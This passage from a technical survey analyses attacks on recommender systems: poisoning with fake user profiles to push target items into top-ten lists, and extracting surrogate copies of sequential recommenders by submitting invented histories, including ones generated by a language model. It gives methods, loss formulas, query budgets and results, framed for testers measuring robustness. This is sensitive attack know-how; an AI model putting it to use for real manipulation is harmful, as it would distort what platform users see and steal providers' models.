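| Music | 1% | 18.0 | 24.9 | 20.5 | 25.7 |
| Music | 5% | 57.0 | 58.3 | 56.5 | 60.2 |
| Yelp | 0.3% | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| Yelp | 0.5% | 16.2 | 23.0 | 16.5 | 22.6 |
| Yelp | 5% | 64.4 | 68.1 | 65.3 | 68.1 |

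On Yelp, about 58 fake users (0.5%) got the target item into the recommendation lists of more than a fifth of real users. Most of the improvement over Li's attack comes from aiming at the top-ten list, since it remains even when the loss counts all users. Selecting influential users adds little, although it helped in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and attack size that Fang and colleagues tried. The choice of attack matters most when there are few fake users. With 0.3% fake users on Music, the best attack does about five times as well as Li's, but at 5% the two perform nearly the same.

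These results are for a recommender with no defences. Fang and colleagues also trained a classifier on 800 fake and 800 genuine profiles and removed every user it flagged before training the recommender. On Yelp, this reduced the influential-user attack's result from 22.6% to 4.7% with 0.5% fake users, and from 68.1% to 45.0% with 5%. The classifier had been trained on the same attack it faced. Even so, a tester should keep the live system's filters in place when measuring the full-knowledge attack, or a limited attacker will look weaker by comparison than it is.

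Tang and colleagues object that Li's and Fang's gradients are both incomplete because they include the direct effect of a fake rating on an item's embedding but omit the effects that follow as the other embeddings adjust. Computing the exact gradient requires unrolling, which means storing the model's parameters at every training step and working backwards through all of them.

Unrolling takes memory proportional to L × m, where L is the number of training steps and m is the number of model parameters. For the MovieLens-1M data, with 64 numbers per embedding and four bytes per number, one copy of the parameters takes about 2.4 megabytes, so 10,000 training steps would need 24 gigabytes. The larger Steam data would need almost 900 gigabytes. The extra computing time also grows with L × m, and the attacker repeats this computation at every update of the fake profiles.

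An attacker can save memory by unrolling only the last few training steps. Tang and colleagues tried this on artificial data with 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items, using matrix factorization for both the attacker's model and the victim. The target item's HR@10 was 0.568 when they worked back through all 100 steps and 0.368, or 65% as much, when they worked back through only the last five, which took about a twentieth of the memory. They warn that the ratio could be quite different on other data. The experiment also used one fake user for every nine real ones, far more than most attackers could manage.

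The other way to save memory is to choose a model in which the first part of the gradient isn't zero. Tang and colleagues built one, an autoencoder that reads and reconstructs an item's whole column of the table, including the fake users' entries. Because the fake data enter directly into the predictions, the attacker gets a usable gradient without unrolling. The resulting attack was weaker, and adding many unrolled steps made it much stronger, but unrolling all 100 steps did not give the best result. Tang and colleagues suspect that the slight errors in a shortened gradient help the search escape poor solutions, much as random noise helps in ordinary training.

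Researchers are still studying how to reduce the computation that repeated training requires. Session 14 of ACM RecSys 2024 included a paper by Wu and colleagues on speeding up the retraining of surrogates.

### What a wrong belief costs

Li's formula can also show how much an attacker loses by being misinformed. Shrink every embedding to a single number. No real user has interacted with the target item, and the model treats those empty cells as zeros. One fake user with embedding u has interacted with it, which counts as 1. Training then picks the target's embedding v to minimize

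λv² + Σ(0 − xᵢv)² + (1 − uv)²,

where the xᵢ are the real users' embeddings. Setting the derivative to zero gives

v = u / (c + u²), with c = λ + Σxᵢ².

So c summarizes the real users and the penalty on large embeddings. With λ = 1 and six real users who all have embedding 1, c is 7. Each real user's score for the target is then v, which the attacker wants to make as large as possible.

A fake user with a tiny u has almost no effect on the target. A huge u doesn't work either, because a small v is then enough to bring uv close to 1. The best choice is u = √7, about 2.65, which gives v = 0.189, compared with only 0.093 for u = 10.

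Suppose the attacker has seen two of the six real users and believes that c is 3. They choose u = √3 and get 0.173, which is 92% of the best possible value. The curve is flat near its peak, so a moderate error in c reduces the result only slightly. With a tenfold error, an attacker who thought c was 70 would get about 57% of the best value.

Being misinformed affects the attacker's forecast much more than the attack's result. With c = 3, they would expect v to reach 0.289, two-thirds more than the value they actually get. An attack measured only on the attacker's model can therefore look considerably more effective than it is.

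The example's main simplification is that attackers choose an embedding directly. Real attackers choose ratings or clicks, which training turns into an embedding while also changing everyone else's. The example also leaves out competing items. If the last item in a user's top ten scored 0.18, the well-informed attacker would get the target into the list and the other would not, so an attack that reaches 92% of the well-informed attacker's score could still get no hits.

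### Taking knowledge away

*Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* (2023) and *Spattack* (2025) both object that published attacks tend to assume more interaction data than a real attacker would have. *Data Poisoning Attack against Recommender System Using Incomplete and Perturbed Data* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2021) is among the papers that address this problem directly. A tester can also take a white-box attack and remove one piece of the attacker's knowledge at a time.

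Fang and colleagues tested an attacker who saw only some of the ratings and did not know the victim's embedding size, which was 64. The attack worked better as the attacker saw more ratings, and it remained more effective than the imitating version of Li's attack. A wrong guess about the embedding size made little difference, which suggests that defenders can't count on outsiders needing to know such settings.

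Fang and colleagues gave their attacker the most useful ratings, though. They chose the visible data by starting at the target item and moving outwards, first to the users who had rated it, then to the other items those users had rated, and so on. Someone collecting public reviews might well work in this order, so the set-up is realistic for a review site, but it favours the attacker more than a random sample of the same size would. The attacker also knew that the victim used matrix factorization.

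Huang and colleagues tested random gaps in the attacker's knowledge against NeuMF, a recommender that combines an inner product of embeddings with a small neural network. They rejected solving the two-level problem directly as too slow, because each fake user could need thousands of updates, with retraining after each one.

They instead train a "poison model", a copy of the recommender with an extra term in its loss that pushes it towards promoting the target. The copy approximates what the victim would look like after a successful attack. The attacker creates a fake user who has interacted with the target, uses the copy to predict what else that user would like, and adds the highest-scoring items as filler. Each time the attack uses an item, it multiplies that item's chance of selection by a constant such as 0.9, so later fake users connect the target with a wider range of items.

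The table shows HR@10 on MovieLens-1M for random target items, with 5% as many fake users as real ones. Without an attack, HR@10 was 0.0017. The bandwagon attack draws a tenth of its filler items from the most popular items, and the matrix-factorization attack is Li's plain version.

| Attack | All ratings known | 30% of ratings known | All ratings of 30% of users known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random filler items | 0.0069 | 0.0069 | 0.0069 |
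| Bandwagon | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | 0.0057 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.0060 | 0.0040 | 0.0035 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.0099 | 0.0092 | 0.0091 |

Huang's attack scored 0.0092 with 30% of the ratings and 0.0099 with all of them, a difference of about four users out of 6,040. Measured as a gain over the rate without an attack, the result with 30% was 91% of the result with all the ratings. But 30% of MovieLens-1M is still some 300,000 ratings, and the dataset is unusually dense, so an attacker with 30% of a sparser shop's data might lose much more of the gain.

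How much of its gain an attack keeps with fewer ratings also depends on the attack. Li's attack kept only 53% of its gain with 30% of the ratings, and it never did better than choosing filler items at random. Huang and colleagues suggest that it does poorly because it was built for a simpler kind of model, so optimizing against the wrong model can apparently be worse than not optimizing.

Every such comparison should report the gain of the random attack alongside that of the full-knowledge attack. The random attack uses almost no knowledge, yet it achieved 63% of the full-knowledge gain. A black-box attack that achieved 60% would have been slightly worse here than random filler items, though 60% would sound impressive without that baseline.

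Huang and colleagues also tested the same fake users on a victim model with a different number of neural-network layers from the attacker's. The attacker still had all the training data. Each cell shows HR@10 before and after an attack with 5% fake users.

| Data and target items | Victim with the expected layers | Victim with altered layers |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, random | 0.0025 → 0.0151 | 0.0023 → 0.0150 |
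| MovieLens-100K, unpopular | 0 → 0.0206 | 0 → 0.0141 |
| Last.fm, random | 0.0024 → 0.0243 | 0.0009 → 0.0214 |
| Last.fm, unpopular | 0.0003 → 0.0161 | 0.0001 → 0.0184 |

Not knowing the number of layers barely weakened the attack for random MovieLens items but reduced its effect by about a third for unpopular ones. For unpopular artists on the music service Last.fm, the attack worked better on the altered victim than on the one it was designed for. Huang and colleagues changed the victim and kept the attack the same, so the altered victim may just be easier to manipulate. To measure how much not knowing the number of layers weakens the attack, a tester would have to design a new white-box attack for the altered victim and compare the two attacks on it.

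The attack also has a weakness at smaller sizes that the results at 5% don't show. With 1% fake users and random Last.fm items, it reached 0.0022 on the altered victim, while random filler items reached 0.0024. On the original victim, the white-box attack had reached 0.0068, compared with 0.0048 for random filler items. Optimization therefore lost its advantage when the attacker had few accounts and the wrong layers. Both victims were versions of NeuMF, so an entirely different type of recommender is a harder test of transfer.

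White-box results also vary widely between papers. With 5% fake users, Fang and colleagues reached 60% to 68% of real users, while Huang and colleagues never reached 3%. The datasets differ, but the models probably explain much of the gap. Fang's victim model learns only from existing ratings, so fake top ratings make up most of the data on a rarely rated item. Huang's learns from a table of ones and zeros, where an item that few people have interacted with starts at a disadvantage.

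### Why a better attack may exist

An attacker may be able to do better than the white-box result researchers report. The best possible white-box attack would be at least as good as any black-box attack, because an attacker with full knowledge can always ignore some of it. But researchers find their attacks by approximate search, which may miss the best one. If the attack they find puts the target in front of 20% of users, then 20% is achievable, and 25% may be too.

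The search is approximate. It replaces the hit ratio with a smoother loss, treats yes-or-no choices as continuous numbers and rounds them at the end, and may settle on a solution that is better only than its close neighbours. With Tang's autoencoder, for example, a shortened gradient beat the exact one. The results also depend on the attack's settings. Huang and colleagues gave each fake user 30 filler items by default, but in their test on unpopular MovieLens-100K items, the attack worked best with 20.

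In *Revisiting Injective Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Li, Di and Chen (2022) show how much an attack's results can depend on its loss alone. They kept the two-level problem and examined which real users most affected the search. They split the users of MovieLens-100K into three groups by how strongly the recommender already associated them with the target item, then ran Tang's attack with 1% fake users. The users with the weakest association produced the largest gradients, so the attack was optimized mostly for them, but their hit ratio hardly improved.

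This follows from the loss that Tang and colleagues used, −log p, where p is the target's share for a given user. It gives each user a weight of 1 − p, so a user for whom the share is 0.01 has a weight of 0.99, and one for whom it is 0.5 has a weight of 0.5. That makes sense if the aim is to raise the target's score for every user, but an attacker with few accounts does better to focus on the users who are nearly won over.

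Li, Di and Chen replaced it with a loss whose pull grows as the user's score for the target rises, but drops to zero once the target is in the list. They also added a term to spread the effect across groups of users with different tastes, because large groups otherwise dominate the search. The new attack beat the earlier ones on three datasets with the same number of fake users, so the earlier results were not an upper limit on what an attack could achieve.

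A tester should therefore run several white-box attacks and keep the best result. If an attack that uses less knowledge later beats it, that attack becomes the new yardstick, since a fully informed attacker could also have run it.

A real limit needs a proof that covers every possible set of fake profiles. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides one for a recommender designed for the purpose. This recommender trains many small recommenders, each on a random sample of users, and recommends the items with the most votes from them. If there are few fake users, many of the samples contain none. For example, with 6,040 real users, 10 fake ones and samples of 500, about 42% of the samples have no fake users. From the vote counts, Jia and colleagues calculate how many of a user's recommended items must stay recommended whatever the fake users do, even if the attacker has full knowledge and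 each fake user rates any number of items. They estimate the votes from 100,000 small recommenders, with at most a 0.1% chance that any user's guarantee is wrong.

The ensemble reduced accuracy only slightly. On MovieLens-1M, with a simple item-similarity method as the base, the share of relevant items in the top ten fell from 27.0% to 26.3%. The guarantee limits general degradation but doesn't rule out promotion. If seven of a user's ten items are certain to stay, the target item could still take one of the other three places. The guarantee also applies only to recommenders built in this way, so it sets no limit on an attack's effect on an ordinary LightGCN or SASRec. For those, the tester has only the strongest attack found so far to measure against.

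## Collecting input-output pairs from the recommender

An attacker with no real interactions can collect training data for a surrogate by inventing user histories, submitting them to the victim and recording the ranked lists it returns. These lists are useful even though the histories are fake, because the surrogate has to copy the victim's output. The main decision is which histories to invent. The victim returns a list for any sequence of items, but its lists for absurd histories may reveal little about what it recommends to real customers.

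### Random and autoregressive histories

Yue and colleagues compared two ways of inventing histories. Both require the attacker to know which items exist.

The random method draws items uniformly from the catalogue until the history reaches a fixed length. The attacker records the victim's top 100 after every item, so the history A, F, C yields three pairs: one list for A, one for A and F, and one for all three.

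The autoregressive method uses the victim's own recommendations to extend the history:

1. Draw one item at random and submit it as a one-item history.
2. Record the list that the victim returns.
3. Draw one item from that list and add it to the history.
4. Submit the longer history and repeat from step 2 until it reaches the chosen length.

Sequential recommenders learn to predict the next item in real histories, so a history built from their predictions tends to resemble the data they learned from. Drawing each item from the whole recommended list, instead of always taking the top one, makes the histories more varied. Favouring the higher-ranked items worked about as well as giving every item the same chance. Zhang and colleagues build their queries this way in their 2026 framework.

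In the main experiment, the attacker collected 5,000 histories, each with 200 items for MovieLens-1M and 50 for Steam and Beauty. The surrogate had the same architecture as the victim. The table shows Agr@10.

| Dataset | Victim | Random | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | NARM | 0.605 | 0.747 |
| MovieLens-1M | SASRec | 0.516 | 0.662 |
| MovieLens-1M | BERT4Rec | 0.488 | 0.593 |
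| Steam | NARM | 0.642 | 0.722 |
| Steam | SASRec | 0.556 | 0.702 |
| Steam | BERT4Rec | 0.490 | 0.667 |
| Beauty | NARM | 0.511 | 0.425 |
| Beauty | SASRec | 0.213 | 0.357 |
| Beauty | BERT4Rec | 0.043 | 0.291 |
| Average | | 0.452 | 0.574 |

Autoregressive data won in every case except NARM on Beauty.

Surrogates trained on random data did better on accuracy than on agreement with the victim. They had the higher recall@10 in four of the nine cases, and for NARM on Steam the surrogate scored 0.849 against the victim's 0.848. Yue and colleagues attribute this to the last click. Even after a random history, the victim's list reflects what tends to follow the final item, which is often enough to predict a user's next choice. Copying how the victim combines the last item with earlier ones is harder, probably because random histories contain few of the combinations that real users produce.

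Both methods require a recommender that accepts any history. LightGCN learns an embedding for each user in its training data, so it can't directly produce recommendations for an invented user. *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions* (2025) extends data-free extraction to such models by adding a component that generates interactions. On LightGCN, this approach outperformed methods that need real data by 17.4%.

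### A language model as the user

Picking at random from each list simulates a user with no particular taste. *LLM4MEA* (Zhao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to simulate a user with stable preferences. The model reads item titles, so the attacker needs to see those as well as ID numbers.

At each step, the language model receives the victim's list, a shortened history and a description of the user's tastes, and returns the title it would choose. The history serves as the model's memory. Once it exceeds a set size, the attacker keeps only an equal number of items from its beginning and end to limit the length of the prompt. When the history is long enough to show a pattern, the model summarizes it, and later prompts include this summary as the description of tastes to stop the choices from drifting.

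The attacker also shuffles the victim's list before showing it to the model, because the model tends to choose items near the start. In a test with 100 unrelated Beauty products, the model made 70% of its choices from the first 30 positions, compared with the 30% expected if position had no effect.

Finally, the attacker adds enough random histories to cover an expected 90% of the catalogue. This takes about 2.3 draws per catalogue item, because later draws increasingly repeat earlier items. For Beauty, that is about 125,600 draws, or 2,500 histories of 50 items. The experiments used 5,000 histories in total. If the random ones count towards that total, half of the Beauty data was generated without a language model, compared with about 12% of the Steam data.

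The table shows Agr@10 when the surrogate and victim have the same architecture. Games is an Amazon dataset with 23,464 items. The last column is for a surrogate trained on a limited sample of the victim's real training data.

| Dataset | Victim | Random | Autoregressive | Language model without random histories | Full LLM4MEA | Real histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | NARM | 0.626 | 0.321 | 0.400 | 0.639 | 0.605 |
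| Beauty | SASRec | 0.641 | 0.597 | 0.622 | 0.720 | 0.753 |
| Beauty | BERT4Rec | 0.701 | 0.244 | 0.286 | 0.674 | 0.705 |
| Games | NARM | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.622 | 0.673 | 0.626 |
| Games | SASRec | 0.542 | 0.608 | 0.632 | 0.712 | 0.750 |
| Games | BERT4Rec | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.635 |
| Steam | NARM | 0.690 | 0.748 | 0.746 | 0.781 | 0.766 |
| Steam | SASRec | 0.720 | 0.763 | 0.791 | 0.807 | 0.813 |
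| Steam | BERT4Rec | 0.584 | 0.729 | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.774 |
| Average | | 0.627 | 0.565 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.714 |

On average, LLM4MEA came close to the result with real histories. Zhao and colleagues report that it improved agreement by 37.7% over the autoregressive method. That figure is close to the average of the nine separate percentage gains. One large gain, from 0.244 to 0.674 for BERT4Rec on Beauty, inflates that average. Comparing the column averages instead gives a gain of 23%. Over random data, the gain is about 11% by either calculation.

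Most of LLM4MEA's advantage comes from the random histories. Without them, the language model averaged 0.595, only 0.03 above the autoregressive method and below plain random data. With them, it reached 0.697. The comparison omits the simpler alternative of mixing autoregressive data with random histories and using no language model. Until someone tests that mixture, it's unclear how much the language model contributes.

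When GPT-4o mini chose five items from each list, the attack on NARM on Beauty used 102 million tokens, which cost $7.69. Choosing one item at a time would have cost about $38. Three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave agreement of 0.603 to 0.634 in the same setting, compared with 0.639 for GPT-4o mini, so the attack doesn't depend on one company's product.

Random data beat the autoregressive method in four of the nine cases: all three victim models on Beauty, and BERT4Rec on Games. It also beat LLM4MEA against BERT4Rec on both Beauty and Games.

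### Why the victim's suggestions leave gaps

Autoregressive data have exposure bias, because items that the victim rarely recommends rarely enter the histories. The attacker can freely choose only the first item of each history and has to take every later item from the victim's lists. With 5,000 histories, random first items would cover about 77% of the MovieLens-1M catalogue, 32% of Steam's and 9% of Beauty's. By contrast, 5,000 random histories of 50 items would cover about 99% of the Beauty catalogue.

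When Zhao and colleagues attacked NARM on Beauty, they tracked how quickly the victim's lists ran out of new items. After 50 rounds of the autoregressive method, the lists contained almost nothing that had not already appeared. Further rounds produce more lists but provide little information about the rest of the catalogue. The surrogate therefore has little basis for predicting the victim's response when a real customer's history includes a product missing from those lists.

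They also compared the invented data with the victim's training data using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the frequencies of single items, LLM4MEA's divergence was 65% lower than that of autoregressive data but only 11% lower than that of random data, which implies that random histories were generally closer than autoregressive ones to the real mix of items. For pairs of neighbouring items, it was 5% lower than that of autoregressive data and 16% lower than that of random data, so autoregressive data came closer to what real users choose next. An attacker needs data that matches both the mix of items and the order in which users choose them, which probably explains why the mixture in LLM4MEA did well.

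Random histories have a further advantage when the victim ignores the order of items. Zhao and colleagues shuffled the histories they submitted and checked how much of the top 100 stayed the same. BERT4Rec kept at least 98% of its list on Beauty and Games but only 66% on Steam, so a random order loses almost nothing in the two cases where random data beat LLM4MEA. NARM and SASRec kept only 74% and 80% of their lists on Beauty, yet random data still beat the autoregressive method there, so coverage must matter too.

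The two papers report very different results for surrogates trained on random data. For BERT4Rec on Beauty, Yue and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.043 and Zhao and colleagues 0.701, with the same number and length of histories. Each team trained its own victim, and other training settings differed too. The teams also chose which version of the surrogate to keep in different ways. Yue and colleagues checked whether the surrogate predicted the next item in the invented history, while Zhao and colleagues compared the surrogate's whole list with the victim's. In a random history, the next item has no connection to the victim's list, so the earlier check may have kept poor surrogates. If so, part of the autoregressive method's original advantage came from the training procedure.

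Experiments on denser data fit the coverage explanation but don't prove it. Yue and colleagues made versions of Beauty that kept only users and items with at least k interactions. As k rose from 5 to 8, autoregressive agreement rose from 0.651 to 0.791 for SASRec and from 0.561 to 0.717 for BERT4Rec. But this filtering also shrinks the catalogue, so the increase could come from having more data per item, fewer items to cover, or both.

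Another remedy is to change how the attacker samples from each list. *Sim4Rec* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that autoregressive histories contain too many popular items and too many repeats. Its attacker doesn't know real popularity, so it counts how often each item has appeared in the histories generated so far. An item's weight is 1 if it has not appeared, 1/2 if it has appeared once and 1/3 if it has appeared twice, with a different formula for more frequent items. The attacker then halves the weight of any item already in the current history. This favours items that have appeared less often, but only if they are in the victim's list.

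Wang and colleagues then train a generator on these histories and reward it for producing new ones on which the surrogate and the victim disagree, to avoid using queries on histories where the surrogate already imitates the victim well. They report better extraction than earlier methods on three datasets. But each reward depends on the victim's output, so a fair comparison has to include the queries used to train the generator.

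### What a budget of 5,000 means

Yue and colleagues count their budget of 5,000 in whole histories, not lists, so the number of lists collected is 5,000 times the length of each history.

The last column of the table shows how long collection would take at four requests a minute, the pace another research team used on live websites.

| Dataset | Histories | Items in each | Lists returned | Days at four requests a minute |
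|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 5,000 | 200 | 1,000,000 | 174 |
| Steam | 5,000 | 50 | 250,000 | 43 |
| Beauty | 5,000 | 50 | 250,000 | 43 |

On MovieLens-1M, the attacker reads about as many lists as the dataset has ratings, and each list ranks 100 films. Describing this as "5,000 queries" makes the attack sound much less demanding than it is.

The difference between counting lists and counting complete histories matters when setting a rate limit. A limit of 5,000 lists would stop this attacker after 25 MovieLens histories or 100 Steam histories, which is 0.5% or 2% of the data in the experiments, while a limit of 5,000 complete histories would not restrict the attack. But modestly reducing the number of lists may achieve little, because Yue and colleagues found that agreement rises quickly with the first histories and then levels off. To choose a limit, a tester should measure agreement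 with several different numbers of lists.

The number of lists also depends on the method. An attacker who adds five items from each list, as in the version of LLM4MEA that uses fewer queries, needs only about ten lists to build a history of 50 items. Over 5,000 histories, that would be 50,000 lists instead of 250,000, provided the attacker trains only on the lists seen along the way. A random attacker can request even fewer, one at the end of each history, because the items don't depend on the victim's answers. An autoregressive attacker can't do this, since each new item comes from the previous list. Two methods with the same number of histories may therefore request very different numbers of lists, though requesting fewer may affect how well the surrogate agrees with the victim.

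Offline, submitting a history means passing a list of numbers to a function. Some live interfaces may also accept a history directly, but if a service recommends only from an account's recorded activity, each invented history needs an account with exactly that activity. Submitting 5,000 histories would then require 5,000 accounts, or 5,000 resets of an account's history. Yue's poisoning attack on MovieLens-1M adds only 60 fake users, so collecting the training data could require far more fake activity than the attack itself. If the platform learned from that activity, the victim would also change while the attacker was trying to copy it. A threat model should therefore state whether the victim stores the submitted histories.

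### Reading lists that are already public

Many sites publicly show a list of similar items on each item's page. In *Reverse Attack*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained a surrogate on such lists from Amazon, Airbnb and the streaming service NetEase Music. They started at a random item, recorded its list, moved to one of the listed items, favoring those ranked higher, and repeated. This resembles the autoregressive method, but each list belongs to an item instead of an invented user. The attacker only reads pages, and one visit per item is enough. At four requests a minute, the limit the researchers set themselves, reading 50,000 pages takes about nine days.

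They gathered the MovieLens data differently, by rating films on the site and recording the personal recommendations that followed. This is active querying, because the attacker has to give the recommender something to respond to. All eleven popular websites they surveyed seemed open to at least one of the two methods.

The surrogate consists of an embedding of 128 numbers for each item. Training pulls the items on a list towards the item whose page displays it and pushes other items away. Suppose a listed item is at squared distance a from that item and an unlisted one is at squared distance b. One part of the training loss is

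max(0, m + a − b),

where m is a safety margin. If m is 1, a is 0.5 and b is 1.2, the loss is 0.3, and training moves the embeddings until b exceeds a by at least 1. The full loss also uses the angle between embeddings and takes ranks and ratings into account. This surrogate learns which items the victim treats as similar. Unlike a copy of SASRec, it has no component that turns an ordered history into a personal list.

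Zhang and colleagues compared the surrogate's ten most similar items with the ten recommended by the live site.

| Collection | Items collected | Overlap in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, Manhattan | 5,000 | 97.4% |
| Airbnb, New York City | 10,000 | 93.5% |
| Airbnb, United States | 50,000 | 81.3% |
| Amazon, books | 50,000 | 80.1% |
| Amazon, all products | 50,000 | 73.8% |
| MovieLens, larger collection | 5,000 | 79.0% |
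| MovieLens, smaller collection | 2,000 | 74.6% |

The surrogate matched the recommender best where the collected data covered a large part of the catalogue. The data included about a quarter of the Manhattan listings but only 0.014% of Amazon's products, and for Amazon the overlap in the top 20 fell to 50%. An attacker interested in one small category could therefore build a good surrogate from far fewer pages than a copy of the whole site would need.

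These percentages probably overstate what the surrogate learned. The test items came from the collected data, and in Manhattan the 5,000 test items were the entire collection. A high score shows that the embeddings can reproduce lists the attacker has largely already read. Predicting the list on an unvisited page would be a harder test. In a separate experiment, the team trained five recommenders on MovieLens-1M and compared the item similarities in each with those in the surrogate. The correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.68, so the surrogate captured the general pattern but was far from an exact copy.

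For ethical reasons, Zhang and colleagues ran their poisoning attacks only on offline datasets. For Amazon Digital Music, the table shows the percentage of top-ten places that the target items filled. Each range covers three matrix-factorization victim models, and the full-knowledge attacks are the two versions of Li's 2016 attack.

| Fake users | Random filler items | Reverse Attack | Full knowledge |
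|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 4.0–5.2 | 7.6–10.1 |
| 5% | 8.6–8.7 | 35.9–44.6 | 45.2–49.6 |

The method in *Reverse Attack* did worse than white-box attacks in every case here, although the paper's introduction states that it outperforms them. It was still far better than random filler, and with 5% fake users it came close to the full-knowledge result on two of the three victim models.

The attack results are weaker evidence about public lists than they appear, because the surrogates learned from actively collected data. The team had fake users rate items and collected 100,000 sets of recommendations for each offline dataset. As the team describes the method, each set comes from a different fake user, although the smallest dataset has only 943 real users. An attacker limited to public pages would have neither the fake users' ratings nor the personal recommendations based on them.

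## Training a surrogate on ranked lists and checking its match

The usual way to copy a model is distillation, which trains the copy to reproduce the original's scores or probabilities. But a recommender normally returns only a ranked list. The attacker can see that the victim put A above B but not by how much, and learns nothing about the order of items outside the list. The surrogate computes scores, so training has to adjust them until sorting by score gives the victim's list.

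### A loss built from pairs

Yue and colleagues use a loss with two terms. For a list of k items, let sᵢ be the surrogate's score for the item in place i on the victim's list, and nᵢ its score for an item drawn at random from the catalogue. The loss is

L = average of max(0, sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ + λ₁) + average of max(0, nᵢ − sᵢ + λ₂).

The first average is over the k − 1 pairs of adjacent items on the list. A pair adds nothing once the higher-ranked item outscores the other by at least λ₁. The second average is over all k listed items, and an item adds nothing once it outscores the random item it is paired with by at least λ₂.

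Suppose the victim returns A, B, C and the surrogate scores them 2.0, 2.4 and 1.0. It scores the random items 0.5, 1.8 and 0.2. The margins are 0.5 and 1.0, as in the Steam experiments.

| Comparison | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A above B | 2.4 − 2.0 + 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B above C | 1.0 − 2.4 + 0.5 | 0 |
| A above first random item | 0.5 − 2.0 + 1.0 | 0 |
| B above second random item | 1.8 − 2.4 + 1.0 | 0.4 |
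| C above third random item | 0.2 − 1.0 + 1.0 | 0.2 |

The two averages are 0.45 and 0.20, so the loss is 0.65. Training raises A and C and lowers the second and third random items. B falls only slightly, because the first term pushes it down and the second pushes it up. If the scores could move independently, a step of 0.3 times the gradient would move A to 2.15 and B to 2.35 and cut the loss to about 0.47.

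The example also contains an error that the loss doesn't penalize. The second random item scores 1.8 and C scores 1.0, so the surrogate would recommend the random item over C, but the loss compares each listed item with only one random item. Another draw might catch the error, but random draws seldom include the items that only just missed the victim's list. On Beauty, a draw of 100 items includes any particular product about 0.2% of the time, so the surrogate gets little training in keeping those near misses out of its recommendations.

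Wang and colleagues use a listwise loss in Sim4Rec that compares each listed item with all the random ones. The loss converts the scores into the probabilities of picking A first from all six items, then B from the remaining five, then C from the remaining four. With the scores above, these probabilities are about 0.25, 0.49 and 0.23, and the loss is minus the logarithm of their product, or 3.6. The second random item now counts against C as well. The Sim4Rec experiments don't separate the effect of this loss from the effect of the queries.

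### Giving the top of the list more weight

The pairwise loss treats a swap of the 99th and 100th items as seriously as a swap of the first two. In their 2026 framework, Zhang and colleagues add a term that weights items by position. It converts the victim's list into shares that add up to 1, with the item in place j getting a share proportional to

exp(α^(j−1) / τ),

where α is 0.97 and the temperature τ is 0.5. The surrogate's scores for the same items also become shares, and the new term is the KL divergence between the two sets,

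KL = Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ),

where p is the victim's share and q the surrogate's. The full loss is a weighted average of this term and the pairwise loss. The pairwise part remains necessary because the shares cover only listed items, so the KL term can't push unlisted ones down.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a three-item list whose shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The surrogate scores used above correspond to shares of 0.35, 0.52 and 0.13 at a temperature of 1, which gives a KL divergence of 0.13. Training changes each score in proportion to the difference between the item's two shares, so A's score rises, B's falls by nearly as much and C's barely changes.

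The experiments use settings that favor the top positions much less than this illustration does. With α at 0.97, the first of 100 items gets about 3.3% of the total weight and the last gets 0.5%. The top ten together get 26%, compared with 10% if every position counted equally.

On MovieLens-1M, raising α from 0.7 to 0.97 improved Agr@1 by about 18% and Agr@10 by about 10%. Zhang and colleagues see this as confirmation that the loss matches the way human attention declines down a list. Human attention seems irrelevant here, since the surrogate is copying a ranking that another model computed. A higher α also flattens the weighting. At 0.7, every item after about tenth place has almost the same share, so the term provides almost no information about their order. The improvement may simply come from using more of the list.

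The table gives Agr@10 when the surrogate has the victim's architecture. ME-MIA is an earlier attack that combined BPR with a margin loss.

| Dataset | Model | Pairwise loss | ME-MIA | Position-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | NARM | 0.747 | 0.724 | 0.757 |
| MovieLens-1M | SASRec | 0.662 | 0.711 | 0.724 |
| MovieLens-1M | BERT4Rec | 0.581 | 0.569 | 0.631 |
| Steam | NARM | 0.722 | 0.752 | 0.763 |
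| Steam | SASRec | 0.702 | 0.767 | 0.782 |
| Steam | BERT4Rec | 0.607 | 0.695 | 0.721 |
| Beauty | NARM | 0.381 | 0.369 | 0.468 |
| Beauty | SASRec | 0.423 | 0.424 | 0.433 |
| Beauty | BERT4Rec | 0.342 | 0.345 | 0.362 |
| Average | | 0.574 | 0.595 | 0.627 |

The new loss did best in all nine cases, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The 23% improvement on Beauty that Zhang and colleagues highlight is for NARM; SASRec improved by 2% and BERT4Rec by 6%. In five of the nine cases, the pairwise figures repeat those that Yue and colleagues published in 2021, except that 0.607 replaces the original 0.667. The victims' accuracy differs between the two papers, so in those cases the surrogates trained with the two losses were apparently copying different victims. The average gain of 0.032 over ME-MIA is probably a better guide than the 0.053 over the pairwise loss.

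Their ablation, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, measures the success of a profile-pollution attack rather than agreement. For BERT4Rec on MovieLens-1M, the new loss raised success from 0.817 to 0.837, while a new way of choosing the polluting items raised it only to 0.819. The loss evidently helped more, but confirming a two-point difference would require repeated training runs.

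### Learning from the surrogate's mistakes

In *Few-Shot Model Extraction Attacks Against Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Liu (2024) keep the pairwise loss and add comparisons that the surrogate gets wrong. Suppose the victim ranks an item 20th and the surrogate ranks it 33rd. The attacker starts at 20th place on the surrogate's list and moves down to the first item that the victim didn't list. Training then penalizes the surrogate until the misplaced item scores at least 0.5 higher than the unlisted one. A second term corrects items that the surrogate ranks too high, and Zhang and Liu call the two terms together a bidirectional repair loss.

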